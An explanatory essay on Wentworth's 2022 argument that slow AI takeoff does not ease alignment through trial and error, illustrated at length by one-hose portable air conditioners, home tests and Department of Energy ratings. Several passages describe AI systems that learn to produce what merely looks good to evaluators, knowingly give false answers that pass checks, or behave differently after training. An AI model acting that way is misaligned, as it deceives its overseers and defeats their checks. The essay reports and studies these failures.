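# Wentworth's air-conditioner argument about slow AI takeoff

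## What the argument says and which view it answers

In April 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that very powerful AI would not be much easier to align if it arrived gradually. The main example was a portable air conditioner. Wentworth published the argument on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, in a post called *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. The post drew more than a hundred comments, many of them about air conditioners.

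Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people actually want. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counts an AI as misaligned if its behavior is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. Its example is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are false but that pass human checking. This is close to Wentworth's worry, because the people checking the answers see nothing wrong.

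### Slow takeoff, and why many people expect it to be safer

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about how long it will last and use the word "slow" differently. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the scale from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who became Wentworth's main critic on air conditioners, proposed a different test in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". He counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

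Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast by everyday standards. At 3% growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. To double in four, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come near. The takeoff is called "slow" because the upheaval comes in stages, and Bostrom would probably have called it moderate. The important feature for Wentworth's argument is also that the takeoff is spread over years, with weaker systems in wide use before the strongest ones exist.

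Christiano expects a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a hugely powerful AI would still have an enormous impact, so the worse version should transform the world first. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, answers that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has nowhere near 10% of the effect. His example is chimpanzees, which have most of a human's brain machinery but have not built spaceships. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as the leading gradualist, though Christiano still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three. Wentworth calls the assumption of a slow takeoff dubious, but grants it for the sake of argument.

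Why would slow be safer? Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, set out much of the case in the same month as Wentworth's post, in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the few people who already worry about it have to do most of the research. In a slow one, many parts of the alignment problem turn up first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. The companies that sell those systems then have their own reasons to work on the faults. The worried few can look ahead for whatever the industry is going to miss. The post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds a related claim, that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level or better.)

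AI companies have since built their safety plans on this sort of reasoning. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from what happens. Shah and colleagues rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general ability will not make large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort rise gradually. They write that this lets them test their approach as they go and catch assumptions that fail only at higher levels of ability. They need a series of intermediate systems to learn from, but they do not assume that progress will be slow, and the series could in principle go by quickly.

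Researchers quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* state this view more bluntly. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would suffice, thinks alignment has turned out easier than people feared, "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK".

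This view rests on a comparison with other technologies, which Decker makes explicit in *AI Alignment is the Default*. Aviation has no grand theory of why airplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, the authorities require inspections for it, and crashes from that cause stop. Engineers also learn without crashes by testing in advance, and they build in backup parts. Decker expects AI to follow the same pattern.

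Wentworth accepts that this view has a lot of intuitive appeal. In every other industry, the view goes, people tried things, saw what went wrong and fixed it, so presumably the same will happen in AI. Wentworth replies that this is not what happened in other industries, which are full of serious faults that nobody fixes because they are not obvious.

### One hose and two

An air conditioner, like a refrigerator, moves heat from the air inside to the air outside, ideally without mixing the two. A portable unit stands entirely in the room, so it needs a way to bring outdoor air in. In a two-hose unit, one hose draws outdoor air from the window to the hot side of the machine, and the other blows that air, now hotter, back out. Room air enters and leaves through separate vents, so the two streams exchange heat without mixing.

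A one-hose unit draws all its air from the room, splits it into two streams and pumps heat from one to the other. The cooler stream blows back into the room and the hotter one goes out of the window. Losing that air lowers the pressure indoors slightly, so outdoor air leaks in through cracks and openings in the house, which is called infiltration. People run air conditioners on hot days, so the incoming air is usually warm, and it replaces air that the machine had already helped to cool.

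One commenter was understandably puzzled by this, since a two-hose unit also draws in hot air from outside. The two-hose unit still has an advantage because that air passes through the machine and leaves without mixing with the air in the room.

A one-hose unit does cool the room. Its exhaust is hotter than the outdoor air, so the air going out carries away more heat than the air leaking in brings back. The first version of Wentworth's post gave some readers the opposite impression because it described a machine that cools the space right in front of it and fills the rest of the house with hot air. Wentworth then clarified that the unit will "cool down a room on net" but wastes so much of its cooling that buyers who understood the problem would not plausibly choose it to save the modest cost of a second hose. In the comments, Wentworth put that cost at roughly $30. The amount a one-hose unit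 wastes became the most disputed number in the discussion.

The example came from experience. Wentworth bought a one-hose unit for a heat wave in 2019, searched the box for the second hose, and then found that the machine had a socket for only one. By Wentworth's account, it cooled the apartment poorly.

For the 2022 post, Wentworth searched Amazon for "air conditioner" and sorted the results by average customer rating. After a couple of pages of evaporative coolers and what looked like one used window unit, the first new air conditioner was a one-hose portable rated 4.7 out of 5 stars. Only four of its 104 reviews gave one star, and none mentioned that the machine pulls hot air into the house. Wentworth assumed that some reviews were fake, but too few to produce such a high rating if most customers were unhappy.

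Wentworth explains why customers like the single-hose air conditioner. It rolls on wheels, the single hose is easy to set up, and anyone standing in front of it feels cold air. They may notice that the rest of the house is still hot, but a house is hot in summer anyway, so very few people will blame the air conditioner.

### The argument step by step

Wentworth did not number the steps of the argument. Set out in order, they run like this:

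1. The flaw is large and cheap to fix. A one-hose unit throws away a big part of its cooling, and a second hose costs little.
2. Buyers would pay for the fix if they saw the flaw. The market leaves it alone because they do not see it, or do not trace it to the machine.
3. Such flaws are common, and neither regulators nor the passage of time removes them.
4. The hard part of alignment consists of such flaws.
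5. Therefore a slow takeoff does not make alignment importantly easier through iteration, that is, through building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again.

Premises 1 and 2 are about one household product, and people can check them with thermometers, official efficiency ratings and product reviews. Premise 3 extends the argument from that product to the world at large, and Wentworth's post supports it only briefly, with three more examples. Most charities have mediocre impact, Wentworth writes, but donors cannot see the impact and keep giving. Fewer than half of medical research findings hold up when somebody repeats the study, but doctors and patients expect small effects anyway, so they cannot easily tell that a treatment is useless. Business software sells by looking good to the managers who approve the purchase, so successful products tend to have great dashboards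 and salespeople but to be bad otherwise. Wentworth bases this last example on firsthand experience in the industry.

These cases differ in how easily each person could notice a problem. The donor never receives the charity's services, and the manager may never have to use the software. The patient does take the treatment, but cannot distinguish a small benefit from the normal variation of an illness. The owner of the air conditioner is in the best position, because they live with the product every day and are mistaken only about why the next room is hot. It would be striking if even this person missed the flaw, which helps explain why Wentworth led with the example.

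Wentworth argues that regulators, too, act only on problems that are obvious to them. A regulator may know more than a layman, but politicians choose the regulators, directly or indirectly, and would have to be able to tell real expertise from fake. He also argues that people who have not noticed their air conditioner drawing in hot air will not start noticing if everyone waits a few years.

The argument is harder to apply to experts, since anyone who designs air conditioners knows about infiltration. Wentworth agreed in the comments that the problem "should be very obvious to experts". The example is meant to show what a typical consumer misses, and readers are meant to extrapolate to things that experts miss, in medical research for example. Wentworth also noted that the experts' knowledge had not removed the economic incentive to make the product.

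Premise 4 is about AI. The most basic plan for aligning a system is to collect human judgments about which things are good and bad, and then train the system to produce the good ones. Wentworth argues that this plan can fail in two ways. First, when people mistake something bad for something good, training rewards the mistake, and the system learns to produce what looks good to them. Second, the system may behave well in training and then do something else in new surroundings. Wentworth admits that the second failure is less centrally about obviousness, but argues that if anyone could see it coming, the developer could easily handle it by not releasing the system. But nobody can tell from good behavior in training whether the system will behave well later. On this account, the problems that people can readily see are the easy ones, and somebody will probably solve them without special effort.

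Wentworth argues that a far more capable AI would also be far better at making things look good. This is his reply to the possible objection that faults in AI, like those in ordinary industries, should only get so bad before everyone notices.

The conclusion is narrower than the post's title suggests. Wentworth writes that alignment is not importantly easier in a slow takeoff, "at least not due to the ability to iterate". When questioned in the comments, Wentworth clarified that extra time soon stops helping people who look for problems by trying things and seeing what goes wrong, but is "still valuable for progress via other channels". Wentworth mainly has theory in mind, particularly mathematical tools for looking inside a system whose behavior reveals nothing. The five steps also don't address other reasons for wanting a slow takeoff, such as OpenAI's hope that society will have time to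 adapt. At the end of the post, Wentworth goes further and professes not to care much about takeoff speeds, because the technical problems are much the same either way. The premises don't quite support this, since they only concern trial and error.

That claim still matters for what people should do. A week later, in *Preregistration*, a post announcing a home test of the air conditioner, Wentworth argued that if fatal problems with AI are likely to go unnoticed, researchers may miss them too, and should focus on deep understanding and on ways of noticing what their own models leave out. If people usually notice big problems and fix them, it makes more sense to help existing institutions do that a little better. In the comments, Wentworth gave the example of making AI companies liable for the damage their systems cause, which would help a lot if people notice the damage and mostly fail otherwise.

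Wentworth also acknowledged that the air conditioner was a cherry-picked example, so even if everything said about it were true, it would be weak evidence that the world is full of unnoticed flaws. But Wentworth thought that if a cherry-picked example turned out to be wrong, that should count as some evidence against the claim.

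## How much difference a second hose makes

Wentworth thought a second hose would roughly double a portable unit's cooling. Christiano thought a one-hose unit lost only 25-30% of its cooling. If Christiano was right, the design flaw that Wentworth's argument starts from is a fairly ordinary inefficiency, which buyers might reasonably accept in exchange for a simpler machine.

When the dispute began, Wentworth and Christiano were both relying on rough physics and had not measured anything. Christiano warned that he did not understand how air conditioners work and that nobody should trust his calculation too much.

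### Christiano's formula

Christiano gave his formula in the comments on *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* and explained it under *Preregistration*. He assumed that one-hose and two-hose units blow out air at the same temperature, so that both use the same energy per unit of heat pumped and differ only in infiltration.

Each unit of air that leaves through the hose carries out heat in proportion to the exhaust temperature minus the indoor temperature. An equal amount of outdoor air leaks in to replace it, and brings back heat in proportion to the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature. The efficiency loss, meaning the share of a two-hose unit's cooling that a one-hose unit gives up, is the heat that comes back divided by the heat that went out:

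loss = (outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

Christiano assumed the exhaust was 130°F because people online reported temperatures that high. At that temperature, a one-hose unit keeping a room at 70°F loses 15/60 of its cooling, or 25%, when it is 85°F outside. The loss rises to 30/60, or 50%, when it is 100°F outside, so the unit does worst on the hottest days. The loss would also be larger if the exhaust were cooler than 130°F, because the unit would have to blow out more air to remove the same heat.

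Christiano thought that few people cool a room by 30 degrees, and gave 25-30% as the loss in practice. At one point he tied this figure to cooling from 90°F to 80°F, where his formula gives only 20%, though he thought the true loss might be nearer 30%. He later settled on 85°F to 70°F as the typical case.

Part of the disagreement came from the two sides using different baselines. Christiano talked about how much cooling a one-hose air conditioner loses, and Wentworth about how much a second hose adds. With a 25% loss, a one-hose model delivers 75% as much cooling as a two-hose model, so the second hose adds 33%. With a 30% loss, it adds 43%. Wentworth's doubling corresponds to a 50% loss.

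The same conversion works for temperature differences once the room's temperature is steady. Heat enters a room roughly in proportion to how much cooler the room is than the outdoors, so a machine that removes a third more heat can maintain a temperature difference about a third larger. Wentworth first recorded Christiano's prediction as a temperature difference about 20% larger with two hoses, and Christiano corrected this to 33-43%.

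### Two models of mixing air

Wentworth had worked out the factor of two a few years earlier and no longer remembered how, but he offered a simple model that gave the same answer. In the model, the room's air is a mixture of cold air from the machine and outdoor air that has leaked in. If the two flow in at equal rates, the room settles halfway between their temperatures, which would be 75°F with outdoor air at 90°F and cold air at 60°F. A second hose stops the outdoor air from leaking in, so the room would fall to 60°F, twice as far below the outdoor temperature.

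Wentworth watched the machine run and thought the streams were about equal. He most doubted the assumption that the cold air has a fixed temperature. The machine makes its cold air from room air, so if the room is warmer, the air coming out should be warmer too.

A commenter called ADifferentAnonymous changed that one assumption and was surprised by the result. Suppose the machine cools whatever air it takes in by 15 degrees, and it is 100°F outside. The room then settles at 85°F, because that is halfway between the 70°F air the machine blows out and the 100°F air outside. This is the full 15 degrees below the outdoor temperature, as if infiltration had no effect. The commenter did not think the model held exactly, and expected a one-hose unit to use much more energy and take longer to cool the room.

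This variant can't properly handle a two-hose unit, however. Because neither model includes the heat that comes in through walls and windows, a machine that always takes off another 15 degrees would cool the room forever once a second hose keeps the outdoor air out. One doubtful assumption changes the answer from a factor of two to no loss at all, so I would not put much weight on either model.

Christiano's formula is a better guide because it accounts for both the heat going out and the heat coming back. Wentworth at first guessed that it compared two ideal heat pumps, and that Christiano had mistaken an 80% loss for a 20% one. He came much closer to accepting the formula after Christiano explained the derivation and ADifferentAnonymous restated it as an "infiltration tax" on the heat pumped out. The remaining question was which temperatures to use.

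### The cardboard hose test

Wentworth preregistered a test, publishing the method and the prediction before collecting any data. The test used the one-hose unit from 2019 in a roughly square bedroom of about 250 square feet, with the door closed and no direct sun. Wentworth planned to air out the rest of the apartment beforehand so that any air leaking into the bedroom would be at outdoor temperature.

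The second hose was a duct made of cardboard boxes. The unit happened to have two intake vents, each with its own fan, so a duct over one could feed outdoor air to the hot side alone. Several commenters, including Yudkowsky, worried that the cardboard would leak or carry too little air, which would hide some of the benefit. Wentworth replied that the duct would have plenty of capacity because it would be about a foot square, while the exhaust hose was six inches across. Another commenter suggested buying a real two-hose unit and disconnecting its intake hose for half of the test, which would have avoided the problem.

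The outcome measure was the difference between the outdoor temperature and the average temperature at nine points around the room, once the readings had stopped changing. Wentworth measured temperature instead of energy use partly because there was no power meter, and partly because the machine had been bought to cool the room. The main prediction was that the temperature difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses than with one, and Wentworth expected it to roughly double. Wentworth gave the main prediction a probability of 80%, then raised it to about 90% after looking into how the official efficiency ratings work.

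Wentworth published the results in June 2022 in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. It was 85-88°F outside for most of the testing. On low fan, the room was 20.6°F cooler than the outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, an improvement of 10%. On high fan, the figures were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, an improvement of 19%. Wentworth's prediction of at least 50% and Christiano's of 33-43% were both clearly too high.

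A weaker prediction also seems to have failed. Wentworth had given a 60% chance that, with one hose, the far corners of the room would be closer to the outdoor temperature than to the temperature three feet from the machine. But temperatures varied by only about 3°F across the room, which was about 20°F cooler than outdoors. At least in a closed bedroom, the one-hose unit cooled more than the space in front of it.

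The exhaust temperature, by contrast, suggested that a second hose would help more. With one hose it was 98-100°F, far below Christiano's 130°F, and Christiano had said before the test that a second hose might help an unreasonable amount in such a case. On high fan the room was at about 66°F and the outdoors at 85°F, so with exhaust at 99°F the formula gives a loss of roughly 57%, and a second hose should more than double the cooling. Wentworth's calculations from the measured temperatures gave improvements of 75% to 180%.

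The formula probably overstates the benefit of the second hose a little. It uses the same exhaust temperature for both modes, but with two hoses the exhaust rose to 112-119°F, since the machine was heating outdoor air instead of room air. Pumping heat into hotter air takes more work, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap between 75% and 19%.

### Why the measurement went wrong

Wentworth also took readings with the machine off. The room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors and did not get close to the outdoor temperature within an hour. Either the room warmed very slowly, or cooler rooms next door were keeping it cool. Wentworth suspected it was mostly the neighboring rooms.

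In both cases, much of the measured difference between indoor and outdoor temperature did not come from the air conditioner's performance at that moment. If a room would be 13 degrees cooler than the outdoors anyway, both the one-hose and two-hose figures include those 13 degrees, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

Wentworth therefore compared the indoor temperatures directly. The room averaged 68.9°F with the machine off, 66.3°F with one hose on high fan and 63.8°F with two. By this measure, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about the factor of two that Wentworth had expected.

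That should make a reader suspicious, as Wentworth acknowledged. The new analysis was not preregistered, and it supported the original claim after the agreed measure had gone against it. One commenter was annoyed that Wentworth had "doubled-down". Wentworth defended the switch by arguing that a measure chosen in advance usually fails to capture what it was meant to, especially on the first try, but admitted to being slightly concerned about avoiding contrary evidence.

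The comparison also had an error, because Wentworth took the readings with the machine off in the evening, when it had cooled to 82°F outside. In the afternoon heat, the room would presumably have been warmer than 68.9°F without air conditioning, so both setups cooled it by more than Wentworth's figures suggest. Adding the same amount to 2.6 and 5.1 brings their ratio closer to one. A commenter corrected for this by assuming that the room would always be 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors with the machine off. On that assumption, the second hose increases cooling by about 60% on high fan and 30% on low fan. Wentworth called the criticism "very valid".

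The same readings therefore support very different answers:

| Comparison | Fan | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from second hose | Efficiency loss with one hose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees below outdoors (preregistered) | Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% | 9% |
| Degrees below outdoors (preregistered) | High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% | 16% |
| Degrees below the room with unit off | High | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | about 100% | about 50% |
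| Same, corrected for the cooler evening | Low | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | about 30% | about 22% |
| Same, corrected for the cooler evening | High | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | about 60% | about 38% |

The corrected figures look the most reasonable, and they fall on both sides of Christiano's 25-30%, but they are still uncertain. A commenter with experience of such measurements pointed out that a building takes about a day to respond to a change in heating or cooling, so each test should have run for more than a day, while Wentworth's lasted around an hour or less. The same commenter had once done an experiment with fairly expensive equipment and still had errors of about ±1°C (1.8°F), which is more than two-thirds of the cooling that Wentworth attributed to one hose.

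Another commenter tried to correct for the slow response by looking at how fast the temperature was changing in each test. This estimate also gave the two-hose setup nearly double the cooling power. But it relies on temperature drifts of less than a degree, and it assumes that heat enters the room at the same rate in every setup, when infiltration should make the rates differ. The commenter found the whole result frustrating and thought it was hard to be confident of anything based on it.

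At least one known fault in the test made the second hose look less useful than it is. During the one-hose test, Wentworth left the intake hole in the window covering open so that replacement air would come from outside. Some of that air may have gone straight into the machine, which would then have worked partly like a two-hose unit. Someone else with a gap near the hose had noticed this at home, where the machine was taking in air at 86°F while the far side of the room was at 80°F.

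### The estimate of 40%

Christiano said the experiment had not meaningfully changed his best guess. He did change it because of a discussion with denkenberger, a commenter who had studied infiltration from clothes dryers as an energy efficiency consultant. Christiano ended up with three corrections to his original figure, for a room at 70°F when it is 85°F outside.

The exhaust temperature came down from 130°F to about 100°F, which reduces the denominator from 60 to 30 and doubles the loss from 25% to 50%.

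The next correction roughly cancels that one. Christiano assumed that each unit of air blown out draws in an extra unit from outdoors. But air already leaks both into and out of a house, and when a machine lowers the pressure indoors, more leaks in and less leaks out. If the exhaust is small compared with the natural leakage, denkenberger estimated, the extra inflow is only about half of the exhaust, which brings the loss back to 25%.

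This halving may be too generous to one-hose units. Denkenberger noted that in a small, tight home, nearly all of the exhaust would turn into extra infiltration. Even an ordinary house may not leak enough for the halving to hold. By denkenberger's rule of thumb, leakage replaces about 30% of the air in a house each hour. For a house of 2,000 square feet with eight-foot ceilings, that is 80 cubic feet a minute. Air flowing at that rate would move through a six-inch hose at less than five miles an hour, and a portable air conditioner probably blows it out faster.

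Humidity increases the loss further, because an air conditioner has to condense water out of humid outdoor air as well as cool it. For air at 85°F and 50% relative humidity, denkenberger calculated that about 40% of the heat removed goes into condensing water. Extra infiltration therefore adds more work than its temperature alone suggests, while sunlight and heat through the walls bring no moisture. Christiano estimated that this raises the loss from 25% to roughly 40%, though he called his own calculation "super confusing". denkenberger thought it was basically right but put the result nearer 35%. He also doubted that the air in California is usually that humid at 85°F.

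Christiano later summarized the dispute under the original post, giving 40% as the best estimate on paper. He said the loss was too hard to measure at home, because the test's 10% was an underestimate and the data gave no plausible way to correct it. Wentworth replied, "I endorse this summary."

A 40% loss means that a two-hose unit cools about 67% more. This is well above the 33-43% Christiano had predicted and above Wentworth's threshold of 50%, though short of a doubling. The 40% figure comes from a few people's rough calculations for one set of conditions. The loss could easily be 30% in a drafty house in dry weather or 50% in a tight apartment during a heat wave. Even a 30% loss is a substantial flaw, so the first half of Wentworth's first premise holds up fairly well.

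## Whether buyers, reviewers and regulators missed the flaw

A flaw can survive because nobody notices it, or because people notice it and decide the fix isn't worth the trouble. Wentworth's argument holds only if buyers would pay for the second hose if they understood what it does.

### What a second hose costs

In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth compared the cost of a second hose with its benefit. A spare hose sells for about $20 on Amazon, and the whole unit costs $300-500. Wentworth wrote that the gain in cooling would have to fall well below 30% before the second hose even became questionable. Christiano's final estimate implies a gain of 67%, far above that threshold.

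One commenter, who had knowingly bought a one-hose unit, explained that a two-hose unit needs more than an extra hose. It draws in outdoor air through a narrow tube, so the air must move faster, which takes more fan power. It also needs extra ducting to keep the two streams of air apart, and probably a second fan, which makes more noise. Both hoses have to fit in the window. The commenter's own unit was already close to the limits on size, weight, cost and noise. The commenter also moved it every day, and had bought it in hot weather, when getting a cheap machine right away mattered more than waiting for a better one.

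Another commenter, anonymousaisafety, who had built and shipped consumer products, thought Wentworth was ignoring how companies make such decisions. In the comments on *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, they suggested that a second hose might need a bigger box, which could push the product into a more expensive shipping class. A one-hose design with a second hose added might also sell badly, because people searching for one-hose units would never see it and reviewers would compare it with machines designed around two hoses.

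Denkenberger, the former energy efficiency consultant, thought the extra parts would be cheap because one motor can drive two fans and a somewhat larger motor costs little more. He supposed that a second hose would add $30 to the price of a $200 machine and 25% to its cooling. With the price up 15%, the buyer would get about 9% more cooling per dollar and could save money by choosing a smaller two-hose unit. This is a good argument if the extra cost is near $30. Shop prices suggested a wider gap, as the two-hose model that the review site Wirecutter recommended in 2022 cost roughly three times as much as Wentworth's example. That model was also better in other ways, so the price difference doesn't measure the cost of the second hose.

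Several commenters replied that efficiency hardly matters for a machine that runs a few days a year. One of them found that only 3 of the 694 models at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses, and took this as strong evidence that the market had adapted to Dutch buyers' need to get through a short heat wave. Denkenberger replied that even these buyers should care about cooling capacity, and probably didn't realize how much of it they were losing.

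Two-hose units would be rare whether buyers missed the difference or noticed it and didn't care, so the Dutch figure doesn't show which happened. Sales by climate would be better evidence, because buyers who understand the difference should choose two-hose units more often in hotter places.

Americans use these machines more than the Dutch example suggests. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2015), a proposed test rule for portable air conditioners, gives an estimate of 650 kilowatt-hours a year for a household that owns one, which is hundreds of hours of use for a machine that draws about a kilowatt. If a single hose wastes 40% of that energy, a two-hose unit would do the same work with 260 fewer kilowatt-hours, saving $39 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even half that saving would pay for a $30 improvement within two summers. Rare use is therefore not a very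 good reason for a typical American owner to do without the second hose, though convenience might be.

### What buyers can feel

Christiano distinguished the total efficiency loss from the part that buyers misjudge. He argued that people mostly judge an air conditioner by how cool the room gets, and that infiltration affects the room's temperature too, especially if the outdoor air leaks in around the same window. Buyers may overlook the heat that enters other rooms, but they care less about those rooms. He guessed that buyers overestimate the value of a one-hose unit by about 10% on average, and by about 30% if they care equally about the whole house and the rest of it is cool.

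He called this smaller number the Goodhart effect, the gap that opens between a measure and what it stands for when people optimize the measure. Here the measure is how good the machine seems to its owner. Christiano made the estimate when he thought the total loss was 25-30%. If the loss is really 40%, the misjudged part may be nearer 15%.

Common advice on sizing also protects buyers who know nothing about infiltration. Christiano found that websites recommend a portable unit with a nominal 10,000 BTU (a measure of cooling capacity) for a 300-square-foot room, but a window unit with 6,500. Someone who follows this advice gets a machine big enough to make up for the cooling lost to infiltration, though they pay more for electricity.

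The distinction weakens Wentworth's second premise, but buyers may still have missed the flaw. An owner can judge correctly how cool a room is and still not know that it could have been much cooler for a little more money. To learn that, they would have to try both one-hose and two-hose units or find somebody who had. A commenter who bought a one-hose unit at Costco was disappointed with it but worked out why only later. None of the reviews they had read mentioned the problem. Another commenter owned the model in Wentworth's post and was happy with it, because it had cooled their apartment by about 10°C during a 39-40°C heat wave.

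The reviews are also a biased sample. People who care a lot about efficiency often buy a window unit or have a heat pump installed, and may never look at portable units on Amazon. One commenter who bought two-hose models for their efficiency said they wouldn't mention infiltration in a review because they assumed everybody knew about it. Another replied that this illustrated Wentworth's point. The lack of reviews mentioning infiltration is therefore weak evidence that buyers don't know about it, but it still leaves later buyers uninformed.

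### The Wirecutter test

The product-review site Wirecutter had tested a unit that works with either one hose or two, which is close to an ideal comparison. It concluded that two hoses were slightly better but that the difference didn't matter in practice. Christiano cited this finding against Wentworth.

Wentworth first suspected that Wirecutter had tested in cool April weather, but the site described testing during a hot summer week in Boston, and Wentworth conceded the point. Wentworth then found a problem with the sensor placement. One sensor was three feet in front of the machine and the other was six feet away on a diagonal, so the reviewers had not measured the far side of the room.

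The distance may not have mattered much, since temperatures varied little across a similarly sized room in Wentworth's later home test. The bigger problem is probably that a thermometer in one room measures this loss poorly, wherever it stands. Wirecutter ran each machine for only three hours, so the building's slow response and cooler rooms nearby could have hidden much of the difference, as they probably did in Wentworth's test.

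Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, spent about an hour and a half reading about the subject and partly agreed with each side. He thought the loss was 20-30%, which was much less than Wentworth had implied but substantial. He also thought Wirecutter's tests could not detect infiltration properly. Its article mentioned infiltration as a safety risk, because low pressure indoors can draw fumes back out of a gas furnace. He judged that Amazon's ratings were a poor guide and that many buyers were probably being fooled, though regulation was improving matters.

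Even so, Habryka would have followed Wirecutter's advice, because by April 2022 its top pick was a two-hose unit. The top pick had been a one-hose model until shortly before, and the budget pick still was. The new top pick ran both streams of air through a single large tube, so it was about as easy to set up as a one-hose unit. Wirecutter was therefore giving readers a reasonable recommendation, though its test missed much of the reason for it. Habryka added that he might be happy with one hose anyway, since he likes a room with warmer and cooler parts.

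### The official ratings

The US Department of Energy clearly saw the flaw. When it published a 2014 notice about possible test methods, it was already investigating how the flow and temperature of infiltrating air affect portable units (Department of Energy, 2014). In 2015 it proposed lowering a unit's rated cooling to account for that air.

De' Longhi, which makes portable units, objected that outdoor temperatures of 95°F or more occur during only 2.2% of the cooling season. It also argued that some infiltrating air comes from basements or from rooms that other equipment has already cooled. De' Longhi and the appliance makers' trade association suggested that the test assume infiltrating air at 70°F instead. Air at 70°F would have helped to cool the test room, which is at 80°F. Friedrich, another manufacturer, remarked that 70°F was low for weather in which anyone needs an air conditioner.

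Energy efficiency groups and California's utilities supported counting infiltration. The Department kept it in, and answered that much of the air probably leaks in around the window bracket, which usually has no seal. It also didn't want to credit a portable unit with cooling done by another machine.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2016) finalized the test method and created two ratings. The seasonally adjusted cooling capacity (SACC) measures how much a unit cools after accounting for infiltration. The combined energy efficiency ratio (CEER) compares cooling with energy use. If a unit can run with either one hose or two, manufacturers must test it both ways.

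Wentworth found the weak point in how the Department combines its two test conditions. Both assume 80°F indoors. The hotter condition, at 95°F outdoors, counts for 20% of the rating, and the milder one, at 83°F, counts for 80%. The weighted average outdoor temperature is therefore only 5.4°F above the indoor temperature. The Department got 83°F by averaging the 750 hottest hours of the year in each state and weighting the states by how many homes have room air conditioners.

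Under the formula in the 2015 proposal, each pound of infiltrating air brings in about 6.9 Btu of heat at 95°F, counting both its temperature and its moisture, but only about 0.3 Btu at 83°F, because the outdoor air in that condition is slightly drier than the air in the room. The Department estimated that a small change in the test's temperature and humidity settings would reduce the average one-hose unit's cooling by 755 Btu an hour. That implies roughly 14 pounds of infiltrating air a minute, for a unit that provides 7,650 Btu an hour before infiltration.

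| | 95°F outdoors | 83°F outdoors | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the rating | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Heat brought in per pound of air | 6.9 Btu | 0.3 Btu | 1.6 Btu |
| Share of a one-hose unit's cooling lost | about 75% | about 4% | about 18% |

These shares are rough, but they support Wentworth's suspicion that one-hose units do very badly in the hotter condition, which the rating largely fails to reflect. The Department's two-hose units also drew some air from the room, and by the same calculation they caused a bit less than half as much infiltration as the one-hose units. The official gap between the two types is therefore around 10%, close to the 10-15% that Christiano found when he compared the SACC of similar products.

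Wentworth called the rating "utterly bullshit" and thought this sort of failure would generalize. Christiano agreed that the assumptions were too generous, and thought 10°F of cooling was more realistic than 5.4°F, but found the method basically reasonable. He also argued that the Department could have given in to the manufacturers and left infiltration out, but that it would still have noticed infiltration.

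Christiano seems right about that. The experts recognized the problem, measured it and argued about it in public. But the typical conditions they chose for the test made it look small to anyone comparing ratings in a shop, and buyers might not see the rating at all. The listing in Wentworth's post gave no SACC and advertised a mediocre CEER of 6.6 as "super efficient". The flaw was therefore still partly hidden from buyers, even though regulators knew about it. A stricter test and clearer labels would have helped, and neither required a deeper theory of air conditioners.

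### What has happened since 2022

Wentworth wrote that waiting longer does not fix such problems. The history of the federal rules gives this claim some support, but not for the reason Wentworth offered.

The Department of Energy first proposed to regulate portable air conditioners in July 2013, and its *Energy Conservation Program* (2020) set a minimum efficiency for them. The *Portable AC Standard Evaluation Report* (2025) from NEEA, an alliance that promotes energy efficiency in the Northwest, describes this standard as the first to cover all one-hose and two-hose units made in or imported into the United States. The standard does not ban one-hose units. Denkenberger, who had pushed for a stricter standard as a consultant, said portable units still face much weaker requirements than other air conditioners.

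The agency revised its test method in May 2023, in a rule that again dealt with infiltration (Department of Energy, 2023). Manufacturers had to meet the efficiency standard from January 10, 2025, more than eleven years after the first proposal.

Four months later the Department proposed to stop regulating portable air conditioners, one of a large group of proposed rollbacks listed in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE Proposes Rescission or Amendments to Multiple Energy Standards* (2025). Both the efficiency standard and the test method would cease to apply, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks*. The public could comment until July 15, 2025. The Department's page on portable units listed no final withdrawal as of June 2026, and CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code still included the test method in mid-July.

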